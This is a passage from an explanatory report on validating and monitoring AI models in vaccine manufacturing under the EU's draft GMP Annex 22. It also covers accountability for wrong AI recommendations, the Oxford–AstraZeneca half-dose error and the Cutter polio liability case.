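The company must then approve the acceptance criteria before testing starts. Overall accuracy would be a poor criterion. If 2 per cent of batches are weak, a model that passes every batch is 98 per cent accurate but catches none of the weak ones. The factory should set a separate minimum for the share of weak batches that the model catches, and the model must do at least as well as the laboratory test it replaces.

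The test data must represent the whole intended use, including all its subgroups, and be numerous enough to give statistical confidence. Suppose the model must detect at least 95 per cent of weak batches. Even if it detects every one it is tested on, the factory needs 59 weak batches to show this with 95 per cent confidence, because a model that detected exactly 95 per cent would have slightly less than a one in 20 chance of detecting all 59. A factory with one weak batch a year would need 59 years to collect them. Weakening finished vials by heating them would not help, because the model's input is production data, which heating does not change. The factory would have to make weak batches deliberately in small-scale equipment and then show that they resemble full-scale ones. Clause 5.6 discourages generating test data with AI. For some vaccines, the difficulty of obtaining enough test data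 may by itself make it impractical to replace the potency test.

The test data must also be independent of the data used to build the model. Besides separating the staff, a factory that sets test data aside before training must control access to them and keep no other copies. Even if no data leak, independence can fail. If a factory fills two lots from the same bulk vaccine and puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on nearly the same material it was trained on. ISPE accepted the principle of independence but wanted the draft's instructions for achieving it deleted because it considered them too hard to apply. Inspectors would also need those instructions to check a company's claim of independence.

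If the model fails a criterion, or someone leaves out part of the test data, the company has to investigate and justify the failure or omission. For example, it cannot exclude two batches the model missed just by calling them outliers.

The company then examines which features of the data drove the results. The draft suggests tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. A reviewer might discover that the potency model relies mainly on the bioreactor's number, because bioreactor 1 happened to make most of the weak training batches. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international association of research-based drug companies, suggests that "interpretability", or understanding what an output means in context, might be sufficient in manufacturing. But staff could understand what a prediction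 of 82 per cent means without suspecting that it depended on the bioreactor's number.

The draft would require the system to log a confidence score for each test result where applicable. As with undecided vials, someone has to check the uncertain batches. Under the threshold in the table, a batch goes to the laboratory whenever the interval crosses the limit. If that happens to 15 per cent of batches, the factory saves less time than expected but keeps a working laboratory with practised staff. ISPE proposed requiring the log only for models that sort items into classes. A manufacturer could then argue that the requirement did not apply to a potency model, because it predicts a number, although the uncertainty matters just as much.

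Before routine use, the company puts the model, the surrounding system and the manufacturing process under change control, the procedure for assessing and approving every change in advance. Someone must decide whether each change requires a retest and fully justify any decision not to do one. For example, if engineers replace a glucose sensor with one that reads 3 per cent higher, the model's predictions will shift even though the model itself hasn't changed. The company also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes, such as comparing the model file with the approved copy each day.

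### Monitoring for drift

The draft requires the manufacturer to monitor for unplanned changes, using defined measures of drift to check both the model's performance and whether its inputs still fall within the intended use.

Input drift is easier to find because the factory has the data as soon as it makes a batch. It could flag any measurement more than three standard deviations from the training average. With 24 measurements that vary independently and follow a normal distribution, about 6 per cent of ordinary batches would set off at least one alarm, so staff need a rule for responding or they will learn to ignore the alarms. Checking measurements one at a time also misses unusual combinations. For example, the training data may include warm runs and low-oxygen runs but nothing like a run that is both.

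A model can also become less accurate while its inputs look normal, for instance if the cells used to grow the vaccine gradually change in a way that no sensor measures. Only a comparison with laboratory potency results will reveal this, so the factory has to keep testing some batches, even though the model was meant to replace those tests. Suppose the factory makes one batch a week, and the difference between the predicted and measured potency typically varies by 10 percentage points. If the model starts to overestimate potency by 10 points, a single comparison will barely reveal the error. The average of four comparisons varies by only 5 points, so the error begins to stand out. Collecting four results would take about 40 weeks if the factory tested one batch in ten. Testing one in three would shorten this to about 12 weeks, but testing would cost over three times as much per year.

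The draft says that models that keep learning automatically from new data should not be used in critical applications, although Bioprocess Online (2025) describes their appeal. One danger is that such a model can adapt to a fault. If the laboratory's reference standard slowly loses strength, every batch will look stronger by comparison, and the model will learn to predict higher potencies.

IFPMA proposes a compromise in which a company and its regulator use a post-approval change management plan to agree beforehand what an updated model must achieve. EU rules already provide for such plans, as Brendan Cuddy, chair of the EMA's working group of GMP inspectors, noted in an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). The factory could retrain the potency model every six months, test the new version on fresh batches against the agreed criteria and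 then lock it. This would provide much of the benefit of learning while ensuring that every result came from a tested version.

### Language models in critical manufacturing

The draft's most disputed sentence says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". It allows them in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable. The draft gives no explicit reasons, but its scope section implies this argument:

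1. Critical uses need validated tools.
2. Validation needs a fixed model that gives the same output for the same input.
3. Language models do not meet this condition.
4. Manufacturers should therefore not use them for critical tasks.

Almost everyone accepts that critical tools need some proof that they work, but people disagree about which tasks are critical. ISPE objected that the draft never defines "direct impact" and that a division into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk. For example, a language model used to investigate a weak batch might find and summarise similar past deviations for a human investigator, or it might determine the probable root cause. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, distinguishes between these two tasks. The second needs far more evidence that the model works, even if both use the same model and records. It is unclear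 whether the draft would count the first as critical.

The second premise is the weakest. A potency assay that uses living cells might give 78 per cent on Monday and 86 per cent on Tuesday for the same vial. Laboratories validate such assays by measuring how much the results vary, setting limits and checking each run against them. Drapeau uses this example to argue that validation has never required identical results, and Pharmaceutical Online makes the same point about people who inspect vials. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a deterministic camera that misses a certain crack will miss it every time.

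A manufacturer could also test a language model statistically. If the model checks batch records for missing or contradictory entries before release, the company could give it 200 records with known faults, run each ten times and count the misses. If the model has a random 5 per cent chance of missing each fault, taking the majority verdict of three runs cuts the misses to about 0.7 per cent. But if it always misses the same 5 per cent of faults, repeating the check does not help. An assay's errors are mostly scatter around a true value, which averaging reduces, whereas a language model may also invent an entry that does not exist. The comparison with assays therefore shows that variable outputs do not rule out validation, but not that a particular language model would pass.

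The third premise is true of many language models in ordinary use, but not all. A company can download an openly available model, keep the file unchanged on its own servers and set it to always choose the most probable next word. Small differences in how computers round numbers can still occasionally change an answer, though engineers can largely control this. Such a model would be static and nearly or fully deterministic, yet the draft would still exclude it by name. The draft does not mention AI agents, as Drapeau notes, so an agent built on a language model would also be excluded.

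Other parts of the draft give better reasons for caution. Drapeau thinks the ban may not survive, but shows that several clauses would be hard to satisfy with a language model. The manufacturer usually does not know what was in the training data, so it cannot prove that its test cases were absent. The model's explanations may not match how it reached its answers. The probability it assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so a threshold for marking results "undecided" may not work. The supplier of a hosted model can also change it at any time.

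Some of these problems have partial solutions. A model that finished training in June cannot have learned from a deviation report that the factory wrote in September. Testing a fixed version of the model on data newer than its training data therefore makes independence less "unprovable" than Drapeau suggests. The training data might still include similar incidents from earlier years, but that is a serious flaw only if future incidents will resemble the training data less than the test incidents do.

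ISPE recommends assessing a model's confidence with measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A prediction made with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A high average would show that the model's confidence is unreliable. ISPE also lists coherence, or logical consistency, which is much less useful because an invented explanation for a weak batch can be coherent.

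A ban on a whole technology is therefore broader than the argument supports. A better test would be whether the manufacturer can keep the model version fixed, measure the model's errors on fresh data for one defined task, and detect the remaining errors before they reach a patient. A hosted chatbot that its supplier updates without notice would fail the first condition. A frozen model used to find gaps in batch records might meet all three if the existing human check stays in place.

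Drapeau would go further and test the person and the model together. The precedent is the aseptic process simulation, in which operators fill vials with nutrient broth instead of vaccine and staff then check for microbial growth. The simulation tests the room, the equipment and the operators' technique together. A reviewer would likewise qualify for one task with one version of one system, and would have to requalify after a material update. The test would include specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Drapeau concedes that reviewing is harder to qualify than filling, because operators can watch their own process while a reviewer sees only the finished text.

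### The dispute since the consultation

ISPE submitted its comments on 7 October 2025, the day the consultation closed. It asked regulators to allow language models and continuously learning models in critical uses if the manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and justifies their use based on risk. IFPMA called the draft annex's wording very prescriptive and restrictive. It pointed out that EU annexes count as regulation and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S, so a mistake could spread beyond the EU. At a meeting with the EMA in February 2026, European industry associations also asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses. The regulators said they were still listening and had no position on the points raised.

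By April the inspectors' group had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an ISPE conference that one of the main themes was opposition to outright bans on particular technologies. Cuddy told O'Connell in May that the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. It might instead consider a model's impact on quality and patients and how manufacturers could reduce the risk.

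The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions the agency put to experts. Many were about guardrails, the controls placed around a model to block or flag bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain fabricated data, what should happen when they fail, and what human oversight would still be necessary. For example, a guardrail might reject any summary of a potency investigation that contains a number absent from the laboratory record. It would catch an invented result but not a real one copied from the wrong batch.

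The EMA also asked how guardrails can stay effective when the model changes. An update that made the model write "eighty-two" instead of "82" could stop the number check from working without anyone noticing, so the manufacturer would have to retest the guardrail along with the model. Another EMA question was whether some critical decisions would be unsafe to leave to a model under any combination of guardrails and oversight. A likely example is releasing a batch when the model supplies the only evidence of potency, because nobody would discover a mistake before people received the vaccine.

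EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry bodies as leads for all six topics on the first day. EFPIA had three topics, including the limits of risk reduction, while the Parenteral Drug Association had two and ISPE had one. These bodies know the factories, but they had campaigned for a looser text, so the drafting group had reason to seek evidence elsewhere. The EMA had invited academics and other regulators, and it asked the topic leads to report disagreements between experts. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in a closed session the next day.

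The EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not appear to have published one. There is no final annex either, so the exclusion remains the published draft position. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan schedules the final text to go to the Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 for publication. The same minutes put the public consultation on AI in safety monitoring in the second quarter of 2027, so vaccine developers will have detailed European rules for factories well before they have them for side-effect reports.

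### What to secure from an outside supplier

Many manufacturers will buy a model or pay to use one on a supplier's computers. Clause 2.2 of the draft requires them to have and review the validation documents, whoever built the model. The EMA asked its experts how companies could keep change control visible and preserve independent audits when a model runs in the cloud. Drapeau observes that this is a matter for the contract first and the factory's procedures second.

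The contract should require notice of every change that could affect the output. Drapeau lists the model itself, the standing instructions that a supplier adds to each request, the safety filters and the supporting infrastructure. If a retest takes six weeks, two weeks' notice is too short, so the manufacturer also needs the right to stay on the old version until the retest is finished. The manufacturer should also check for unannounced changes. With a deterministic model, it could run 100 stored inputs each morning and compare the answers with the originals. If an update altered 3 per cent of answers at random, this check would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it on the first morning.

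The manufacturer needs access to the supplier's test evidence, including results for relevant subgroups and how many times the supplier reused the test data. The manufacturer should add tests on its own products, and the contract should forbid the supplier from training on those test cases so that the tests stay independent.

Audit rights let the manufacturer check the supplier's account, for instance by comparing the change notices it received with the supplier's internal change log. They should extend to subcontractors, since the company selling the software may rent the model from another. A large AI company may refuse customer inspections and offer an outside auditor's report instead. That may be enough for a tool that drafts training material, but for a potency model the manufacturer should at least be able to question the auditor and see the evidence behind the answers.

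The manufacturer needs to be able to stop using the model without stopping production. For potency, this requires keeping the laboratory test validated and staff practised in running it. The manufacturer also needs to be able to export every record in a readable form. EU manufacturers must keep batch records for at least five years after certification, and a supplier may retire a hosted model long before then. Investigators could still read the stored input and output, but they could rerun the prediction only if the contract obliged the supplier to preserve the old version or deposit a copy with a third party.

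A small vaccine developer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It can instead run a fixed model on its own servers, which prevents unannounced changes but makes the developer responsible for testing and maintenance. Or it can keep the supplier's model out of critical work. A supplier's promise of compensation would not replace any of these terms, because it would not help the quality unit decide whether a batch is potent enough.

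## Responsibility when an AI recommendation is wrong

Good records let investigators reconstruct a decision, but they do not settle whether anyone deserves blame for it. If a potency model passes a weak batch, its developers may say that they tested the model properly, and the person who released the batch may say that the model had passed it. Some philosophers think both excuses can be sound at once, which would leave nobody to blame.

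### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual hands over control by telling the operator what the machine will do. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns, so the argument runs:

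1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. A learning system's particular output depends on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control.
3. Neither of them therefore had enough control over that output.
4. Nobody else had more control, and the system itself is not something we can blame.
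5. So it is unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have foreseen that particular wait.

The second premise fits vaccine work less well than it fits lifts. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the EMA wants models frozen in late-stage trials, and draft Annex 22 calls for the same in critical manufacturing. Anyone can run a frozen model to see what it does with a given input. But what a neural network has learned can't be read from it, so its owners know only how it behaves on the cases they have tried. A frozen potency model can therefore still give a result they didn't expect for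 an unusual batch.

In a footnote, Matthias considers the objection that a human expert could check every result and take responsibility for it. He rejects it because these machines are meant for situations where no expert is available, like a program that identifies lung cancer cells in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Vaccine developers usually have experts, so in their case his argument is strongest for predictions that no expert can check.

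The other objection is that makers know how often their machines go wrong. Matthias answers that a good error rate does not guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but people who approve a model are not guaranteeing each result. If a quality unit approves a model that passes one in 20 weak batches, it has chosen to accept that rate. It can be asked why, and may be to blame for the rate even if it is not to blame for a particular weak batch.

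### Replies to the argument

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap would result from human choices. People would have to build a system that nobody could control, release it, and accept that nobody should answer for it. A society could build and release such a system but still insist that someone answer for it. Engineers who sign off drawings, for example, already answer for the structures because their profession and the law expect it. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process.

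Medicines law supports this reply by assigning duties in advance. A sponsor is answerable for its trial before anyone chooses an AI model, and a Qualified Person has duties towards a batch before it is made. But assigning a duty in advance cannot make someone blameworthy for an error that reasonable care would not have prevented. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. Signing a dose rationale is such an act. It can oblige the signer to explain the dose and help put matters right, but it does not make them blameworthy if they chose the dose carefully.

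Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where, because a system is autonomous, nobody is responsible for what it did. He then imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its behaviour, but she is plainly to blame. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took due care and meant no harm. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

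Blame for a wrong AI recommendation may depend on whether someone could have foreseen the error. Suppose a vaccine factory predicts potency with a simple formula that passes a weak batch. An engineer could have read the formula and seen which batches it would wrongly pass, so failing to do so may be careless. If the factory uses a neural network instead, nobody could have found the fault by reading it, so missing it may be excusable. However, the factory would still have to justify choosing a model that nobody can read. The EMA accepts an opaque model only if transparent ones perform unsatisfactorily, so only a company that has tried transparent models can use this excuse.

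Königs also argues that any gaps would not matter much. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that it makes no sense to recognise a responsibility gap and not care about it. They mostly disagree about the word "gap". The practical worry, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, is that people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to be careful.

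Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which people dispute in the case of AI. Vaccine manufacturers are closer to having such a standard than most users of AI, because GMP already includes rules for validating a process. A laboratory that uses a model to choose antigens has much less guidance.

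Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem into four responsibility gaps, which can occur even with software that does not learn. The table applies their scheme to vaccine work.

| Gap | Vaccine example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm | A well-tested potency model passes a weak batch, and everyone used it correctly | Agree on a standard of care beforehand, and compensate people without requiring proof of fault |
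| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to one another | An executive cannot say why the model preferred 30 micrograms | Use a simpler model, or base the decision on evidence the executive can explain |
| Public accountability: officials cannot explain a decision to the public | A regulator cannot say how an AI summary affected its view of a side effect | Record how staff used the summary, and require the supplier to disclose how the software works |
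| Active responsibility: people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it | A data scientist assumes that patient safety is the clinicians' job | Write the duty down, and provide the training, time and authority to carry it out |

One remedy rarely closes all four gaps. A tool that explains why the model recommended 30 micrograms may help the executive, but it does nothing for a volunteer injured by that dose.

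### Many contributors, and the reviewer who takes the blame

Suppose a sorting model ranks a report of a child's seizure so low that nobody reads it for two months. The supplier trained the model mostly on reports about adults. The vaccine company tested it on the previous year's reports, few of which were about children. An IT manager raised the threshold for urgent reports to shorten the queue, and the head of safety cancelled the weekly check of low-ranked reports during a staff shortage. Each could say that their own part was small.

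When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Political theorists called this the problem of "many hands" long before machine learning. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society* listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, along with people accepting bugs as inevitable, people blaming the computer, and software owners refusing to accept liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails.

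The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap because these people controlled their own parts, and several of them may have been careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat many hands as one cause of the culpability gap, whereas Königs separates the two because many hands can cause trouble without any autonomous system. His usage is more helpful to a company because the remedies differ. When many people contributed, investigators can trace the failure and ask each person to account for their part, as Johnson suggests. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility for opaque medical AI. That works best if the company writes down each share beforehand and makes one person accountable for how the parts fit together. In the seizure example, nobody had the job of noticing that changing the threshold made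 the weekly check more important.

Madeleine Elish described the opposite error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This could happen in the safety department that cut its staff so far that the six remaining assessors have to skim reports. If the company dismisses one of them for approving a wrong classification, it will appear to have dealt with the problem, even though the executive who cut the team had far more control over the error rate.

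Blaming the wrong person in this way differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. But a gap can lead to misplaced blame, because people who are angry about a harm may blame someone unfairly if they cannot find anyone who deserves it.

As a partial safeguard, the EU's GMP guide requires a manufacturer that attributes a deviation to human error to justify this and take care not to overlook faults in the process or system. The company can check for such faults by giving the same case to other reviewers, mixed in with ordinary cases so that they do not know which one matters. Suppose reviewers normally catch 70 per cent of the model's errors. If this error was no harder to catch than usual, the chance that at least four out of five colleagues would miss it is only about 3 per cent. If four or more miss it, the company should examine the task before disciplining the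 original reviewer.

### How an organisation investigates a failure

Suppose a factory released a vaccine batch because its potency model predicted 92 per cent of the reference strength, and stored samples later test below the 70 per cent limit. The factory has to contain the problem before it finds the cause, because waiting would leave people exposed to more weak vaccine. The quality unit stops using the model for release, holds any batches still in the warehouse, returns to the laboratory test and decides with the regulator whether a recall is necessary.

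Staff must also preserve the evidence before anyone repairs or retrains the system. They should save the model, its inputs and the logs, and take accounts from the people involved while memories are fresh. They should take each account separately, because people who discuss an event together tend to settle on one version of it.

Investigators can find the step that failed by replaying the decision and changing one thing at a time. They first run the stored model on the stored input. A result other than 92 would suggest that someone had changed the software or its settings. If the result is 92 again, they compare the input with the raw instrument readings. In this example, they find that a new oxygen sensor has been reading too high since 3 February. With corrected readings, the model predicts 74 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 88. The interval crosses the limit, so the batch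 would have gone to the laboratory. The sensor error is enough to explain the release.

If the model had passed the batch even with correct readings, investigators would have had to ask whether the batch was outside the model's intended use or the model was faulty. If both the readings and the prediction had been right, the vaccine might instead have deteriorated in storage.

To correct the fault, the factory recalibrates the sensor. It should also find out why the error went unnoticed, and perhaps compare each new sensor with the old one for a week before relying on it. Retraining the operator is a popular corrective action because it is cheap and easy to document, but it would not help here, since the operator had no way to see the error.

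Finally, the factory has to **check other decisions**, which is especially important with models because they tend to repeat their mistakes. US manufacturing rules (21 CFR 211.192) already require investigations to cover other batches and products that the same failure may have affected. If the factory has released 11 more batches since 3 February, it should rerun all 11 predictions with corrected readings and test stored samples, starting with the batches that would no longer pass. It should do the same for any other model that uses the sensor.

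Investigators can do all of this without deciding who is to blame. They need to know what would have prevented the weak batch from leaving the factory, and the answer may be a change that nobody was at fault for not making. To blame someone, the company has to show that they fell below a reasonable standard, given what they knew and could do at the time. The investigation also depends on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if the same interview could end their careers. Companies therefore have good reason to have someone else handle discipline after the technical investigation.

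People should still be punished when they falsify or hide records, knowingly bypass a safety check for convenience, or repeat a careless act after a clear warning. A promise never to punish anyone would therefore go too far. The employees at Emergent's vaccine plant who removed "hold" tags before an FDA inspection were not making an honest mistake. The same rules should apply to managers, and a manager who told staff to skip the sensor checks is more to blame than the technician who obeyed. Ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to know. The owner of Purolea said her AI agent had never told her about process validation. Her ignorance explains the violation, but she had a duty to know about the requirement.

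### The half doses in the Oxford–AstraZeneca trial

In 2020, a measurement problem led to about 1,500 volunteers receiving roughly half the intended first dose of the University of Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. No AI was involved, but somebody had to choose between a number that looked reliable and another that contradicted it, as in many decisions that now depend on models.

The vaccine consists of modified virus particles, and the intended dose was 50 billion. In May an Italian contract manufacturer, Advent, delivered a batch for the UK's Phase 2/3 trial. Advent had measured the batch's concentration with quantitative PCR (qPCR), which counts copies of the virus's genes. Oxford measured it again by spectrophotometry, which estimates the number of particles from the light they absorb, and got a much higher figure. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*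 (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021), the trial paper, reports that the volume containing 50 billion particles by Oxford's method contained only 22 billion by qPCR.

Oxford used its own figure, and the trial began giving the doses on 31 May. Volunteers had milder side effects than expected. The researchers found that an ingredient in the vaccine had interfered with the light measurement and concluded that qPCR was more accurate. Dawn's *'Potency miscalculation'* (2020), a Reuters investigation based on hundreds of pages of trial records, identifies the ingredient as polysorbate 80, a common emulsifier.

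The published documents and the people involved give this account of who decided what:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Measure the batch by qPCR | Advent, as its quality check |
| Trust spectrophotometry and inject a smaller volume | Oxford, which asked the MHRA for permission and received it |
| Switch to qPCR after finding the interference | Oxford, with the MHRA's approval |
| Keep the half-dose volunteers and add a full-dose group, in an amendment dated 5 June | Oxford and the MHRA. Reuters reports that the regulator required the new group |
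| Describe the change to volunteers in a letter dated 8 June | Andrew Pollard, the chief investigator, who signed it |
| Include both groups in the main efficacy analysis | Oxford and AstraZeneca, in a plan that regulators commented on before the analysis |

The MHRA declined to discuss its role with Reuters while it was reviewing the vaccine, so this account of that role comes mainly from the trial's documents. Those documents do not show that Oxford told AstraZeneca about the problem at the time. Oxford sponsored the UK trial, and AstraZeneca referred questions about it to the university.

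Oxford's original choice was wrong but not obviously careless. The team had used spectrophotometry in Phase 1, and Voysey and colleagues explain that the chosen dose was within a safe and immunogenic range by either method. Choosing the smaller volume was also the cautious response to the disagreement between the methods. If Oxford had aimed for 50 billion particles by qPCR and spectrophotometry had been the accurate method, volunteers would have received about 114 billion, more than twice the intended dose.

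Starting the trial before resolving the disagreement is harder to defend. The two results differed by a factor of 2.3, and measuring a sample with and without the emulsifier might have exposed the cause. But thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every day, and delaying the trial also risked harm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Oxford should have waited a week, which is a reason to record who accepted the risk and why.

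A regulator that approves a sponsor's plan shares responsibility for the decision, but the sponsor is still responsible for getting its measurements right. Pollard told Reuters that the dosing decisions "were all done in discussion with the regulator", but the MHRA had to rely on Oxford's measurement and Oxford's reasons for preferring it.

Oxford corrected the fault by amending the protocol within a week of the first low doses, and the developers later introduced several assays to measure concentration. A later manufacturing study, *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*, describes measuring purified vaccine by spectrophotometry before adding polysorbate 80. It also describes checking the qPCR against a sample that Advent had measured.

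The explanations of the half dose were much worse. Fortune (2021) reported that AstraZeneca's head of research called it a "useful mistake", while its chief executive said "it was not a mistake". Two leading Oxford scientists also denied any error, although the trial's own analysis plan called it "a potency miscalculation". One of them, Adrian Hill, denied to Reuters that the team had given the half dose unknowingly. This was partly right, because volunteers continued to join the low-dose group until 10 June, five days after the amendment, so the team knew that the last of them were getting less. But the first volunteers got a half dose because Oxford believed it was a full one.

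The volunteers did not get a full explanation either. According to Global News, Pollard's letter presented the change as a chance to learn how well the vaccine worked at different doses and did not acknowledge any error. The volunteers had agreed to a stated dose and were entitled to know that a mistake had changed it.

The mistake looked fortunate because efficacy was 90 per cent in the half-dose group and 62 per cent among people who received two full doses. But nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, and its members had waited longer for their second injection, so the smaller first dose may not have caused the difference. In any case, whether a decision was careless does not depend on whether its outcome was good or bad.

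### A drifting assay and a failed Phase 2 trial

A similar fault, this time in the antibody test, could mislead a model in the earlier example of the company choosing between 10, 30 and 100 micrograms for Phase 2. In this version, the laboratory tested the 10 and 30 microgram groups in March and the 100 microgram group in June. By then one of the test's chemicals had weakened, so high antibody levels read too low.

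| Dose | True average antibody level | Level the model received |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrograms | 200 | 200 |
| 30 micrograms | 500 | 500 |
| 100 micrograms | 800 | 520 |

The model shows almost no benefit above 30 micrograms and recommends that dose. In Phase 2, antibodies fall below the target level within six months and the trial fails. The laboratory then retests stored Phase 1 samples and discovers the error. Given the corrected levels, the same model recommends 100 micrograms, so it worked as intended with the data it had.

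Who is to blame depends on who knew what. In the first variant, nobody had a warning. The laboratory ran control samples with low and medium antibody levels, as its validated method required, and all the results were normal. The software supplier had told the statistician who owned the model that the model assumed the test did not change. The statistician asked the laboratory about this, and the laboratory replied in good faith that the assumption held.

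In the second variant, the laboratory also ran a control with a high antibody level, which read 35 per cent too low in June. The head of the laboratory logged this, intending to look into it, but sent the results without comment. The statistician had read the supplier's warning but did not ask about the test. In the third variant, the laboratory reported the control's low reading, and a second statistician recommended in writing that it retest the 20 samples from the 100 microgram group, which would have taken two weeks. The head of clinical development approved 30 micrograms that afternoon to keep the trial's start date.

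| Role and duty | Nobody had a warning | The warning stayed in the laboratory | The signer ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data owner** (head of the laboratory): report anything that makes the results doubtful | Did the job | Mainly at fault | Did the job |
| **Model owner** (statistician): check that the data suit the model | Did the job | Partly at fault for not asking | Did the job by passing on the warning |
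| **Reviewer** (second statistician): examine the analysis and object if necessary | Did the job | Not at fault if the log was out of reach | Did the job |
| **Signer** (head of clinical development): ask what could make the recommendation wrong, and refuse if the answer is poor | Must explain the choice, but deserves no sanction | Must explain the choice; at fault if nobody was asked about data quality | At fault, and a sanction is due |
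| **Sponsor** (the company): provide workable procedures and answer for the trial | Answers for the trial and improves the method | Answers for the trial; at fault for letting results travel without their controls | Answers for the trial; also at fault if it rewarded speed over quality |
| **Supplier** (software company): state the model's limits and report known faults | Did the job | Did the job | Did the job |

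The first variant is not a responsibility gap by Königs's definition, because the model's autonomy had nothing to do with the failure. A person plotting the same data by hand would have seen 500 and 520 and probably chosen 30 micrograms too. The case would be a better candidate if the data had been right and the model had still recommended 30 because of a quirk that careful testing had not revealed.

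Even the claim that nobody was careless can be challenged. The laboratory tested all the 100 microgram samples in June and none in March, so no model could have separated the effect of the dose from that of the date. Retesting stored samples from all three groups side by side would have done so. Laboratories often test samples as they arrive, because investigators need early results before they give anyone a higher dose. Skipping the retest may therefore have met the usual standard. The company would find it much harder to excuse the same omission in its next trial.

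In the second variant, each person had part of the information needed to notice the problem, but they were not equally at fault. The head of the laboratory knew that the results were doubtful and clearly had a duty to say so. The statistician was less at fault, because the laboratory had given no sign of a problem. The best correction is a procedure for sending the control results with the data, so that nobody has to know to ask for them.

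The third variant shows how a reviewer can end up in a moral crumple zone. If the second statistician had raised the problem only in conversation, the record might contain only a completed review, and the company could then claim that its reviewer had missed the fault. A sign-off system should therefore let reviewers record an objection and require the signer to answer it before approving the dose.

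In all three variants, once the sponsor has identified the cause, it must look for other decisions based on tests from the same months, including decisions about other vaccines, because the weak chemical would have affected those tests too. It should also tell the Phase 2 volunteers in plain words that faulty data led to their dose, and whether they need another vaccination.

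## Legal liability

If a vaccine with an AI-designed antigen injures a child, there are three separate legal questions: who pays for the child's care, whether the state punishes anyone for breaking the rules, and how the vaccine's maker, the model's supplier and their contractors divide the loss. A public fund may compensate the child even if nobody did anything wrong. A court may also convict an executive for violations at a factory that harmed no one.

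### The Cutter incident

In April 1955, shortly after the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, doctors reported paralysis in children who had received doses made by Cutter Laboratories in California. Salk's method killed the virus with formaldehyde, but some of Cutter's batches still contained live virus. Those batches caused about 40,000 infections, most of them mild, but paralysed more than 160 people and killed ten. Many of the victims caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

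In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, the families of two children paralysed after receiving Cutter's polio vaccine sued the company. The jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but awarded the families damages for breach of implied warranty. Under this warranty, a seller promises that goods are fit for their purpose even if the contract does not say so, and a polio vaccine that can cause polio is not fit for its purpose. A California appeal court upheld the verdict in 1960.

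If a factory today relied on a model to predict that the virus was dead, a family suing on this basis would only have to prove that the vial contained live virus, not that anyone had validated the model badly. Good validation records might clear the staff of blame, but the company would still have to pay damages.

### The 1986 Act

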